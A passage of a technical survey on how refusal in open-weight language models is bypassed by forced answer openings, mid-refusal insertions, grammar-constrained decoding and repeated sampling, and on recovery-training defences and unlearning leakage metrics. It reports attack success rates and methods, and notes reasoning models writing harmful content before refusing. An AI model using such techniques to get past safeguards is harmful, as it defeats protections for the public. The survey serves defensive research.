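If a model tends to continue whatever it finds in the prefix, an attacker can insert harmful text at many points in the answer, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting a refusal off at a random point, appending the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. More than 75% of the time, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B failed to return to refusing. Longer insertions generally worked better, but ten tokens could be enough.

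They also gave a copy of the Llama chat model extra refusal training of the ordinary kind and compared attacks at the two places. The refusal that the model had already written gave it practically no protection. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time at a random point in a refusal and 75.3% at the start of the answer. With 100 tokens, the figures were 85.8% and 84.3%.

The scoring favours the attacker. An attack counted as a success if the next 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so a model that rambled or changed the subject would count as having failed. The experiment shows that refusal often doesn't resume, but it is weaker evidence of how much harmful information came out. The result still means that a developer who trains a model against forced openings, as a later section describes, also has to consider the middle of the answer.

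### Forced openings on fifty models

These experiments used models of at most nine billion parameters. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published a much broader test of 50 open-weight models from six providers, including very large ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

The study used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each request had 23 kinds of opening in five variants each, which gave 115 answers per request and about 20,600 per model. A publicly available copy of Gemma 3 with its refusals already removed wrote most of the openings, so the attack needs little skill.

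Two language models judged the answers. The first rated how much an answer would help with the harmful activity, from 0 to 5, and the second returned a yes or a no. An answer counted only if it got at least a 4 from the first and a yes from the second. Neither judge received the forced opening, so the attacker's words couldn't count as the model's. As a control, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with no opening.

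They report two success rates, which correspond to attackers with different resources. The best-strategy rate uses the kind of opening that worked most often on a given model, and is the share of requests on which at least one of its five variants succeeded. Among the large recent models other than Qwen3-Next Thinking, this ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which any of the 115 answers succeeded, and it was close to 100% for nearly every model.

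The any-strategy rate assumes that the attacker has a checker good enough to pick the useful answer out of 115. Some of the success also comes from repetition. In the control, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 plain attempts, so forced openings could add little. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently until the attacker wrote the opening of their answers.

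Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted the attack best. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Struppek and colleagues placed the forced text at the start of that reasoning. The best general kind of opening succeeded on about 32% of requests, and all 23 kinds together succeeded on 75%. An opening tailored to this model reached 55%, and cutting the reasoning short afterwards raised that to 84%.

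GPT-OSS 120B also resisted while it was reasoning, with an any-strategy rate of only 25%. When the attackers skipped the reasoning stage and forced the opening of the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 points, from 96.2%. But a tailored opening that kept the reasoning succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Reasoning about a request seems to help a model refuse it, but whoever controls the sampler also controls whether the model reasons and what its reasoning contains.

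Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues rightly counted these as successful attacks, because someone running the model on their own computer can read both the reasoning and the answer.

Larger models were no safer. Any-strategy rates were similar at all sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and larger Qwen3-2507 Thinking models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

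Struppek and colleagues also tested copies of three models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. The edited copies of Qwen3-Next Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS 120B gave harmful answers to 78%, 92% and 98% of requests, about as often as the original models did with forced openings. The two methods differed more in answer quality. A judge model rated the edited Qwen3-Next models' answers better in 86% to 92% of comparisons, but for GPT-OSS it rated the answers from forced openings better in 87%.

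The study didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so a confident answer with the wrong voucher code would have counted. Most of the requests were also general questions that need little reasoning. These gaps matter for the guarantees in the previous section because the results show that refusal fails on almost every open-weight model, but don't measure how many bits those models contribute to a weapon.

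Newer models still have this problem. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (November 2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly and with up to 99.4% when they began its answer with one fixed piece of text. The requests included help with cyber attacks, although Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the developer, Moonshot, had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

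### Where refusal breaks inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, shows that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it when an attacker writes the opening of its reply. Kwon trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations at the last token of the request. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short forced opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model then answered had an average harm score of 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

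Kwon notes that the attack could not have changed those scores. A language model computes its activations at each position from that position and the ones before it, so its activations on the request are the same whatever comes later. The experiment also shows that the harm signal was strong to begin with and the model complied anyway, so the failure must lie in what happens at the later positions.

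To find out where, Kwon took the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests and added it back while the model was answering. The test window was the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| A single token at the onset | 9% |

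The early part of the answer therefore accounts for the whole effect. The harm direction seems to have to be added to the forced words, because adding it only to the tokens that the model generated restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. Some of the effect is due to disruption, since random directions of the same size restored 14% of refusals on average in a closely related run, compared with 48% for the harm direction. Kwon also tried replacing the activations at the onset outright. This restored refusal every time, even when the new activations came from harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether information about harm restores refusal.

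Transformers use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In another experiment, Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the forced opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful procedural content fell from 51% to 18%. When an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead, the figures were 1% and 50%. Blocking attention from later tokens in the answer to the opening had almost no effect.

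These results could mean that the forced opening switches off a safety mechanism, or that the model is simply continuing the text in front of it. To distinguish these explanations, Kwon repeated the attention experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has no safety training and so no such mechanism to switch off. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control stayed at 64%. On the 7B base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, with the control at 66%. The opening has a similar influence on models without safety training, which favours the simpler explanation that the model is continuing the text and agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account.

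Some effect of safety training remains. When Kwon stopped the opening from controlling the text that followed, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

The evidence comes from small models and small samples. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, with about 100 requests per condition, and detected refusals by matching phrases. The same opening was less effective on the safety-trained Qwen2.5 7B, which still refused 24% of requests, and blocking attention did not clearly restore refusal in that model. Large recent models may differ even more. Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreement, similar to Kwon's opening, worked on an average of only 19.6% of requests across six large-model configurations, compared with 73.7% for the most effective kind of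 opening. Developers may have trained recent models to recover from the most obvious openings, or those models may handle them differently from Kwon's small ones.

A forced opening can't change the activations on the request, so it can't affect the output of a monitor that reads only those activations. A company that hosts a model could use such a monitor, but someone running the model at home would leave it out.

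### Forcing the format

An attacker can also prevent a refusal without writing any of the answer, by masking out every token that a chosen grammar doesn't allow. If no refusal is valid under the grammar, the model can't refuse, however likely a refusal would be without the mask.

The constrained decoding attack in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* relies on a grammar written for the attacker's purpose. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that the ordinary grammar of a programming language is enough to get a model to write malicious software. Their attack, CodeSpear, sends the harmful request unchanged but requires the answer to be valid Python, which an apology in plain English is not. The mask that blocks ungrammatical tokens may supply many bits of information if the model was very likely to refuse, but none of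 them concerns how to write the malicious program.

The tests covered ten models and 502 requests from two benchmarks. A language model judged the answers, and its ratings agreed with human ratings on 87 of 100 sampled answers. On five models run locally, the average attack success rate rose from 55% without the grammar to 82% with it. On five hosted models reached through an API, including GPT-5, it rose from 22% to 67%. A stricter score counted only code that the judge rated as doing what the request asked. By that measure, the rate rose from 37% to 55% on the local models and from 11% to 37% on the hosted ones.

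GPT-5 often complied with the format harmlessly by writing a placeholder statement that does nothing. On one benchmark, this held the attack's success rate to 55%. When Zhang and colleagues changed the grammar to forbid that statement, the rate rose to 70%. An attacker can easily mask a safe answer that always takes the same form, just as they can mask the word *sorry*.

Their defence, CodeShield, teaches the model many harmless ways to answer in code, so that it can fall back on one when a grammar blocks its refusal. For each of 2,000 harmful requests, they took five unrelated, harmless programs from a public collection. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer a refusal in words to any of these programs, and any of these programs to the malicious program. For comparison, they trained other copies with refusals in words as the only preferred answer.

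| Model, under a Python grammar | Original | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 47% | 8% |

Ordinary refusal training worked well when the models were free to answer in words. On Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, it reduced the attack success rate to 5%, but constraining the output to a grammar raised the rate back up to 77%. CodeShield lowered Llama 3's score on tests of ordinary programming by about 7 percentage points, from 54% to 47%, and changed the other two models' scores by about 2 points.

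Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. For up to ten rounds, a language model read each answer and tightened the grammar to exclude the harmless code it saw. The attack's success rate stayed between 4% and 13%, which is encouraging against an attacker who can only choose the grammar. An attacker with full control of sampling could also write the first lines of the malicious program, and CodeShield's training includes no examples of abandoning a malicious program after it has been started.

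## What repeated sampling recovers

An attacker can also get past a refusal by resampling with the same input. This can recover any output the model still occasionally produces, whether refusal training or unlearning made it rare.

### How small probabilities add up

Suppose each sample contains the wanted answer with probability p, and call such a sample a hit. One sample misses with probability 1 − p. Samples drawn afresh from the same prefix are independent, so k of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

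1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one hit is 63% for 1,000 samples and 99% for 5,000. By the same arithmetic, a tester who draws n samples without a hit can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a billion would take about three billion samples.

The formula applies to a single question. A benchmark has many questions with different values of p, and the average p can be misleading. It is 0.001 in each row below.

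| How p varies across questions | Answered within 100 samples | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every question | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0 for half, 0.002 for half | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 for one question in 1,000, 0 for the rest | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If half the questions have p = 0, the curve stops at 50% however long the attacker continues.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 and scored them with a judge model. For comparison, they took one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

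| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | With at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column, but after about 1,000 samples Llama had answered more of the requests than Qwen. The models also differ widely. Olmo 3 7B still gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests, although a longer search might find harmful answers to some of them.

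### Predicting the risk of a longer search

The best-known attack of this kind, Best-of-N jailbreaking, randomly changes letters and capitals in a request, sends many variants, and keeps any harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues published it in 2024 and found that its success rose steeply with the number of variants. Feng, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4.1 mini with 159 requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). After 1,000 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on 93% of the requests according to one judge and 89% according to another.

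Feng and colleagues wanted to predict such figures from only 100 attempts. The obvious method estimates each request's p from its share of hits and inserts that into the formula. It predicted 77% instead of 93%, because a request with no hits in 100 attempts gets an estimate of p = 0 and so adds nothing to the predicted figure.

Their alternative assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If A(n) is the success rate after n attempts, then for a larger number N

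A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α

where α depends on how many requests have a very small p. For example, if 100 attempts succeed on 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% for 1,000 attempts. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the method reduced the average error at 1,000 attempts from 12.0 to 1.7 percentage points.

Assuming a Beta distribution makes the predicted curve always climb towards 100%, because the distribution doesn't let any group of requests have p exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a variant that allows zeros, using a different attack that succeeded on nearly every draw for some requests and only rarely for a long tail of others. The fitted curve didn't match even the measured success rate, so the paper draws no conclusion beyond 100 attempts.

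A developer who has the weights can use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare outputs with fewer samples. In the detective example, the model opens with *sure* 53% of the time before refusal training and 1.8% afterwards. The developer can draw from the earlier model and count each *sure* as 1.8/53, or 0.034, of a hit. The average is still 1.8%, but estimating it takes fewer draws because hits are common. Angell and colleagues get their unsafe copy by shifting the model's activations away from refusal, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights instead and estimate probabilities down to one in a billion on two small models. They tested events whose probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. The probability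 of harmful answers may be harder to estimate because a judge has to recognise them.

These estimates also show that p depends heavily on wording, so a very small p for one wording is little reassurance. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million samples. They then had another model paraphrase the request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive, and the most effective paraphrase raised the estimate to 28%. The second estimate is easy to check, but nobody has checked the first by drawing millions of samples.

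### The attacker chooses the decoder

Many evaluations use greedy decoding because it gives the same answer every time, but it shows only the most likely one. Suppose a model has been trained to forget that the butler is the culprit in a mystery novel. Asked who did it, the model now names the gardener with probability 2/3 and the butler with probability 1/3. Greedy decoding would always return the gardener, so an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the ending.

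| Decoder | Chance of *butler* per sample | Chance of at least one in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.2, no truncation | 3% | 98% |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 33% | almost 100% |

A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the fifth power, from 2:1 to 32:1. The butler becomes rarer, but 128 samples would still probably include him. With top-p at 0.2, only the gardener remains, which protects the ending from resampling as long as a host controls the setting.

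Huang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) that changing the generation settings can expose a model's vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues point out that Huang's group sampled across many settings but did not search systematically within any one of them.

### Leak@k

Unlearning researchers took up the same problem a little later. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn argued that tests using greedy decoding overlook most of a model's output distribution, and proposed metrics that estimate properties of that distribution from many samples. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) objected that this work measures the average leakage of a single answer, whereas an attacker can draw many answers and keep the one that leaks the most.

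Their own metric gives each answer a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten information it reveals. For k independent answers to one question,

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)]

which is the expected score of the most revealing answer. They then average over questions. If the score is always 0 or 1, leak@k for a single question is just 1 − (1 − p)^k.

One could estimate this by drawing k answers and taking the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number n and average the highest score over every possible group of k answers. With the scores sorted from s_1 (lowest) to s_n, and s_0 = 0, this average is

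Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) · (1 − C(j−1, k) / C(n, k))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimator is unbiased because every group of k answers is itself a fair sample of k.

For example, suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The highest score is 0.2 in one of the six possible pairs, 0.5 in two and 1 in three, so the average highest score is 4.2/6 = 0.7. The formula computes 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1/2, which also gives 0.7. A single answer scores 0.425 on average.

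When each answer scores 0 or 1 and c of the n answers are hits, the estimator reduces to 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). One hit in 200 answers therefore gives an estimated leak@128 of 128/200, or 64%. Putting p = 1/200 into the k-sample formula gives only 47%, because that shortcut is biased downwards.

#### Invented authors

TOFU is a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Developers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 20 of them. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked 400 questions about those 20 authors and drew 200 answers to each. They used a separate model to check whether each answer implied the correct one. The results below are for Llama 3.2 1B at temperature 1 without truncation. GradDiff, NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are unlearning methods explained in a later section.

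| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 29% | 72% | 89% |
| GradDiff | 26% | 65% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 56% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 37% | 55% |
| LoUK | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| Retrained reference | 17% | 45% | 62% |

Leakage rose with k for every model. As in the toy example, truncation mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly flat even at temperature 1, but without truncation it rose even at temperature 0.2. Scholten and colleagues had suggested making the model's outputs less varied during unlearning, but adding this to NPO gave a leak@128 of 76%, no better than NPO alone.

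Generating all 80,000 answers for the attack took about ten minutes. At that rate, 5,000 answers to one question would take less than a minute, though a larger model would be slower.

Averages hid much of the change here too. In one comparison, 19% of the questions leaked under greedy decoding. Under sampling, average leakage fell from 100% to 62% for those questions and rose from zero to 11% for the rest. The overall average rose only from 19% to 20.5%, although many questions that had seemed safe now leaked.

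### Leakage from a model that never learned the answer

The retrained reference in the table's last row never saw the 20 authors, yet within 128 samples it gave the "forgotten" answer to 62% of the questions. A recovered answer in the other rows therefore doesn't prove that the model retained it. Some answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess. The scoring model may also have marked some wrong answers correct, which becomes more likely with more samples.

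The same thing happens in the paper's opening example, from MUSE-News, a benchmark built on BBC articles. The question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. In the worst of 64 samples, the retrained reference produces the right answer, 669, which is easy to guess because it is close to 666.

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to achieve true forgetting. They report the reference's scores but don't adjust the other results for them. Training on the authors raised leak@128 by 26 percentage points, from the reference's 62% to 89%, so most of what leak@128 counts on this benchmark would have appeared without that training. NPO removed about half of the rise and GradDiff about a fifth, while BLUR-NPO and LoUK ended up below the reference.

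The unlearned models also retain some of the knowledge they were meant to lose, which a comparison of averages can miss. One question is about the main field of an author whose books are about leadership. In the worst of 128 samples, the models unlearned with NPO and BLUR-NPO both gave the correct answer, while the retrained reference model answered "psychology". A fair test would compare each unlearned model with the reference question by question.

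A related experiment shows how the remaining information leaks. The question was how much a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and the correct answer was £45.50. Only two of 500 samples leaked it. In those two, the model gave the first digit after the pound sign an average probability of 18%, the second 64% and the last 86%. An attacker who controls sampling can insert the pound sign directly instead of waiting for the model to produce it.

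#### Multiple-choice questions

The baseline matters even more for WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, because there is no retrained model to compare against. A model that picks at random among four options gets the right one at least once in ten samples 94% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage with RMU, another unlearning method, rose with k on the biology questions, but guessing could explain part of that rise. They also asked the questions without options and had a judge model score the answers. Leakage again rose with k at temperature 1 without truncation, which is better evidence that some knowledge remained.

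The NPO model stayed at 26% for every k, which is about chance. NPO had damaged the model so badly that its free-form answers were often gibberish. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it 94% of the time.

### Training against one's own samples

Ordinary unlearning trains on a fixed list of answers, so other wordings of the same information may survive. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called RULE, which searches for them:

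1. Unlearn the model in the usual way.
2. Sample 20 answers to each question about the forgotten authors and 5 to each question about the others.
3. Add the leaking answers to the data to be forgotten, and the correct answers about other authors to the data to be kept.
4. Train on both, then return to step 2. The researchers ran three rounds.

On TOFU, this took about two hours in all, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. Combined with GradDiff, it reduced leak@128 from 84% to 4%. The model's score on the authors it was meant to remember rose from 0.36 to 0.40.

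The result is impressive, but the TOFU test favours RULE because the method trains on the same questions used to test it, and the same scoring model both selects and measures the leaks. On MUSE-News, where the training and test questions did not overlap, the improvement was much smaller. Scores there measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear. RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, its starting point, to 0.68. The score on news the model was meant to retain also fell, from 0.24 to 0.20.

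An attacker can also vary the question. Cheng, Huang and Wang, in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, propose sampling reworded questions as well as answers. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one unlearning method removed 64% of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions that chain two facts together, but only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

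Leakage of 4%, far below the reference's 62%, is also suspicious, because a model without the knowledge should sometimes guess correctly. If a model never names the butler in a story with two suspects, an attacker can infer that the butler did it. When there are thousands of possible answers, it is harder to notice that the model avoids one, but under the reference guarantee any such difference would still count as information about the secret.

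### Recognising a hit

Leak@k measures what an attacker with a perfect checker could recover, because it compares every answer with the correct one. An attacker who has no checker and picks an answer at random gets only leak@1. For NPO on TOFU, the score is 75% with a perfect checker and 21% with a random pick.

A poor checker can make an attack look much more successful than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 harmful requests. Every request had at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase, so the success rate by that test was 100%. A stricter judge model found a harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

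The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of samples by the same formula as the chance of at least one hit. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers will accept at least one of 50 samples about 39.5% of the time, even if all 50 are useless.

Even so, a checker with false alarms can help an attacker a great deal. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts it along with 1% of the others. The attacker then keeps about eleven of the 1,000 samples. If each sample takes a week to test in a laboratory, testing those eleven takes eleven weeks, while testing all 1,000 would take about 20 years.

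If the correct answer is more common than any other, the attacker can find it just by comparing the samples and taking the most frequent answer. This can also work for a procedure if the attacker chooses the most frequent version of each step. It fails when a wrong answer is the most common, which unlearning often causes. If unlearning has made the model prefer a wrong version of one step in ten, this method will give the attacker a procedure that doesn't work, with no sign of which step is wrong.

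Short facts and software are usually the easiest outputs to check, since a login page accepts or rejects a password at once and an attacker can run a program on a test machine. If the model produces a correct output of this kind with only a small probability per sample, that gives little protection once the weights are public. The same small probability can delay an attacker much longer if the output is a laboratory procedure, although an expert who can spot the bad candidates on paper removes much of that delay.

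## Making refusal hold at every point of an answer

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so researchers have tried training models to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer. The aim is for the model to refuse from any point in the answer, which would meet the every-prefix guarantee.

### Training on interrupted answers

Qi and colleagues proposed the basic method in the paper that described shallow alignment. In their extreme example, a developer reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero by making its first token impossible, but the model would still write the rest with certainty if someone forced that token. Training therefore has to lower the probability of the harmful continuation after each partial version of the answer.

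They did this by writing training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In the detective story, the model would read the question of who did it, followed by *sure*, and learn to continue with *sorry*.

If r is the refusal and h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, the training minimises

α · E[−log p(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

The first term is small when the model refuses after k harmful tokens. In the second term, x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, so this term discourages changes to harmless answers. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They used k = 0 half the time and otherwise drew k uniformly from 1 to 100. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training, and needed only 256 harmful examples.

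| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, a search for a string to append to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model lost little usefulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. However, the longest forced opening in the test was 40 tokens, well within the 100 tokens that the training covered.

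### Training against the worst interruption

An attacker can also insert harmful text after a refusal has begun, as Lyu and colleagues showed. Their defence searches for the insertions that the current model handles worst and trains on those:

1. Cut a refusal r at 32 random points, and after each cut add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer h.
2. For each of the 32 partial answers τ, compute Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ). H is the average log-probability per token of the next stretch of h. R is the same average for whichever of four stock refusal openings the model finds likeliest.
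3. Select the τ with the highest Φ, where the model most prefers continuing to refusing, and train the model to produce r from there.

As in the earlier method, a second term preserves the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Lyu and colleagues weighted the two terms equally and compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives attack success rates for 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

| Extra training | Inserted in a refusal, 25 | Inserted in a refusal, 100 | Forced opening, 25 | Forced opening, 100 |
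|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from forced openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on insertions carried over quite well to forced openings, but the reverse was only partly true. Both methods trained on exactly 50 harmful tokens, and forced openings of 100 tokens succeeded about one time in five against either. On Gemma 2 9B, these longer openings succeeded 29.2% of the time after training on insertions and 22.6% after training on forced openings.

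Lyu and colleagues again counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the real rates are probably lower. But the "worst" insertion is only the worst of 32 cuts with one fixed harmful text, and an attacker can also vary the text.

### Ordering the examples from easy to hard

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made refusal deeper without training on partial answers at all. Their method, Staged-Competence, uses DPO on complete pairs of answers, one safe (y⁺) and one unsafe (y⁻). For each pair, DPO minimises

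−log σ(β · [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

where σ is the logistic function, p_ref is a fixed copy of the model called the reference, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the safe answer more strongly than the reference does.

Staged-Competence changes the order of the pairs and the choice of reference. First, the untrained model answers every request. A small separate model turns texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close the texts are. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's answer is closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Kumar and colleagues sort the pairs by this measure and split them into three stages. Each stage begins with its easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a decreasing rate, so about half of its pairs are in use a quarter of the way through.

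After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference. DPO pushes less on a pair as the bracket in the formula grows, so resetting the reference, which returns the bracket to zero, restores the push. Kumar and colleagues' training curves do jump at each reset.

The experiments started from copies of three models that other people had already altered to remove refusals. For each of 400 requests, the attack forced the answer to begin with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful answer.

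| Model | No safety training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The judge read the forced words together with the continuation, so some of the remaining "successes" may owe something to the attacker's own text.

Kumar and colleagues measured depth by comparing the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers before and after training. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered it by 3.3 on average and Staged-Competence by 9.0. In natural logarithms, these drops make a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely with DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with Staged-Competence. Both reductions apply to the exact words of particular unsafe answers, so even the larger one may not stop the model from giving the same content in other words.

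The side effects were modest. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO. The models refused at most 1.1% of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Recovering from harmful reasoning

Models that reason before answering also need to recover from bad reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from that text. The average share of safe answers to 313 harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%.

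RECAP is a training method that uses reinforcement learning. For some harmful requests, the model has to continue from another model's unsafe reasoning, and for some harmless requests, it has to continue from reasoning that leans towards an unnecessary refusal. The model earns a high reward only if it overcomes the bad start. The training leaves the forced words out of the update, so the model never learns to write them.

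When harmful reasoning was forced on the models, RECAP improved the safety score by 24% over the other training methods tested. It also made the models more helpful on harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals. Peng and colleagues report that safety held even when an attacker repeatedly overrode the model's reasoning.

RECAP's reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could receive the full reward by writing the harmful content in its reasoning and then refusing. An attacker who runs the model locally can read that reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on RECAP with a reward that also scores the reasoning, which is closer to what an open-weight model needs.

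### Openings of up to 2,500 tokens

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether recovery training still works much deeper into an answer than the training covered. They needed very long harmful texts, which safety-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and got answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then made other models continue from the opening of these answers, using up to 2,500 tokens, and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens.

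Models without special protection usually stopped refusing after a short forced opening. On AdvBench, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, 25 forced tokens cut their refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that still accepted forced openings, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been given Qi and colleagues' recovery training. After 500 forced tokens, it refused 58.1% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the original model. On three other benchmarks, it refused 47.0% to 61.3% of requests. The model had evidently learned more than how to recover within the first 100 tokens, but it still refused less often as the forced openings grew longer.

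They then proposed two remedies that need no further training of the model. Both use the assistant header, a short marker that chat software places between the user's message and the model's answer. Refusal training teaches a model to decline immediately after this marker. Inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer returns the model to the position where its refusal training is strongest.

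At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the serving program copies the conversation, adds the header again and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program returns it and stops the answer. If not, the program throws the copy away and continues with the original.

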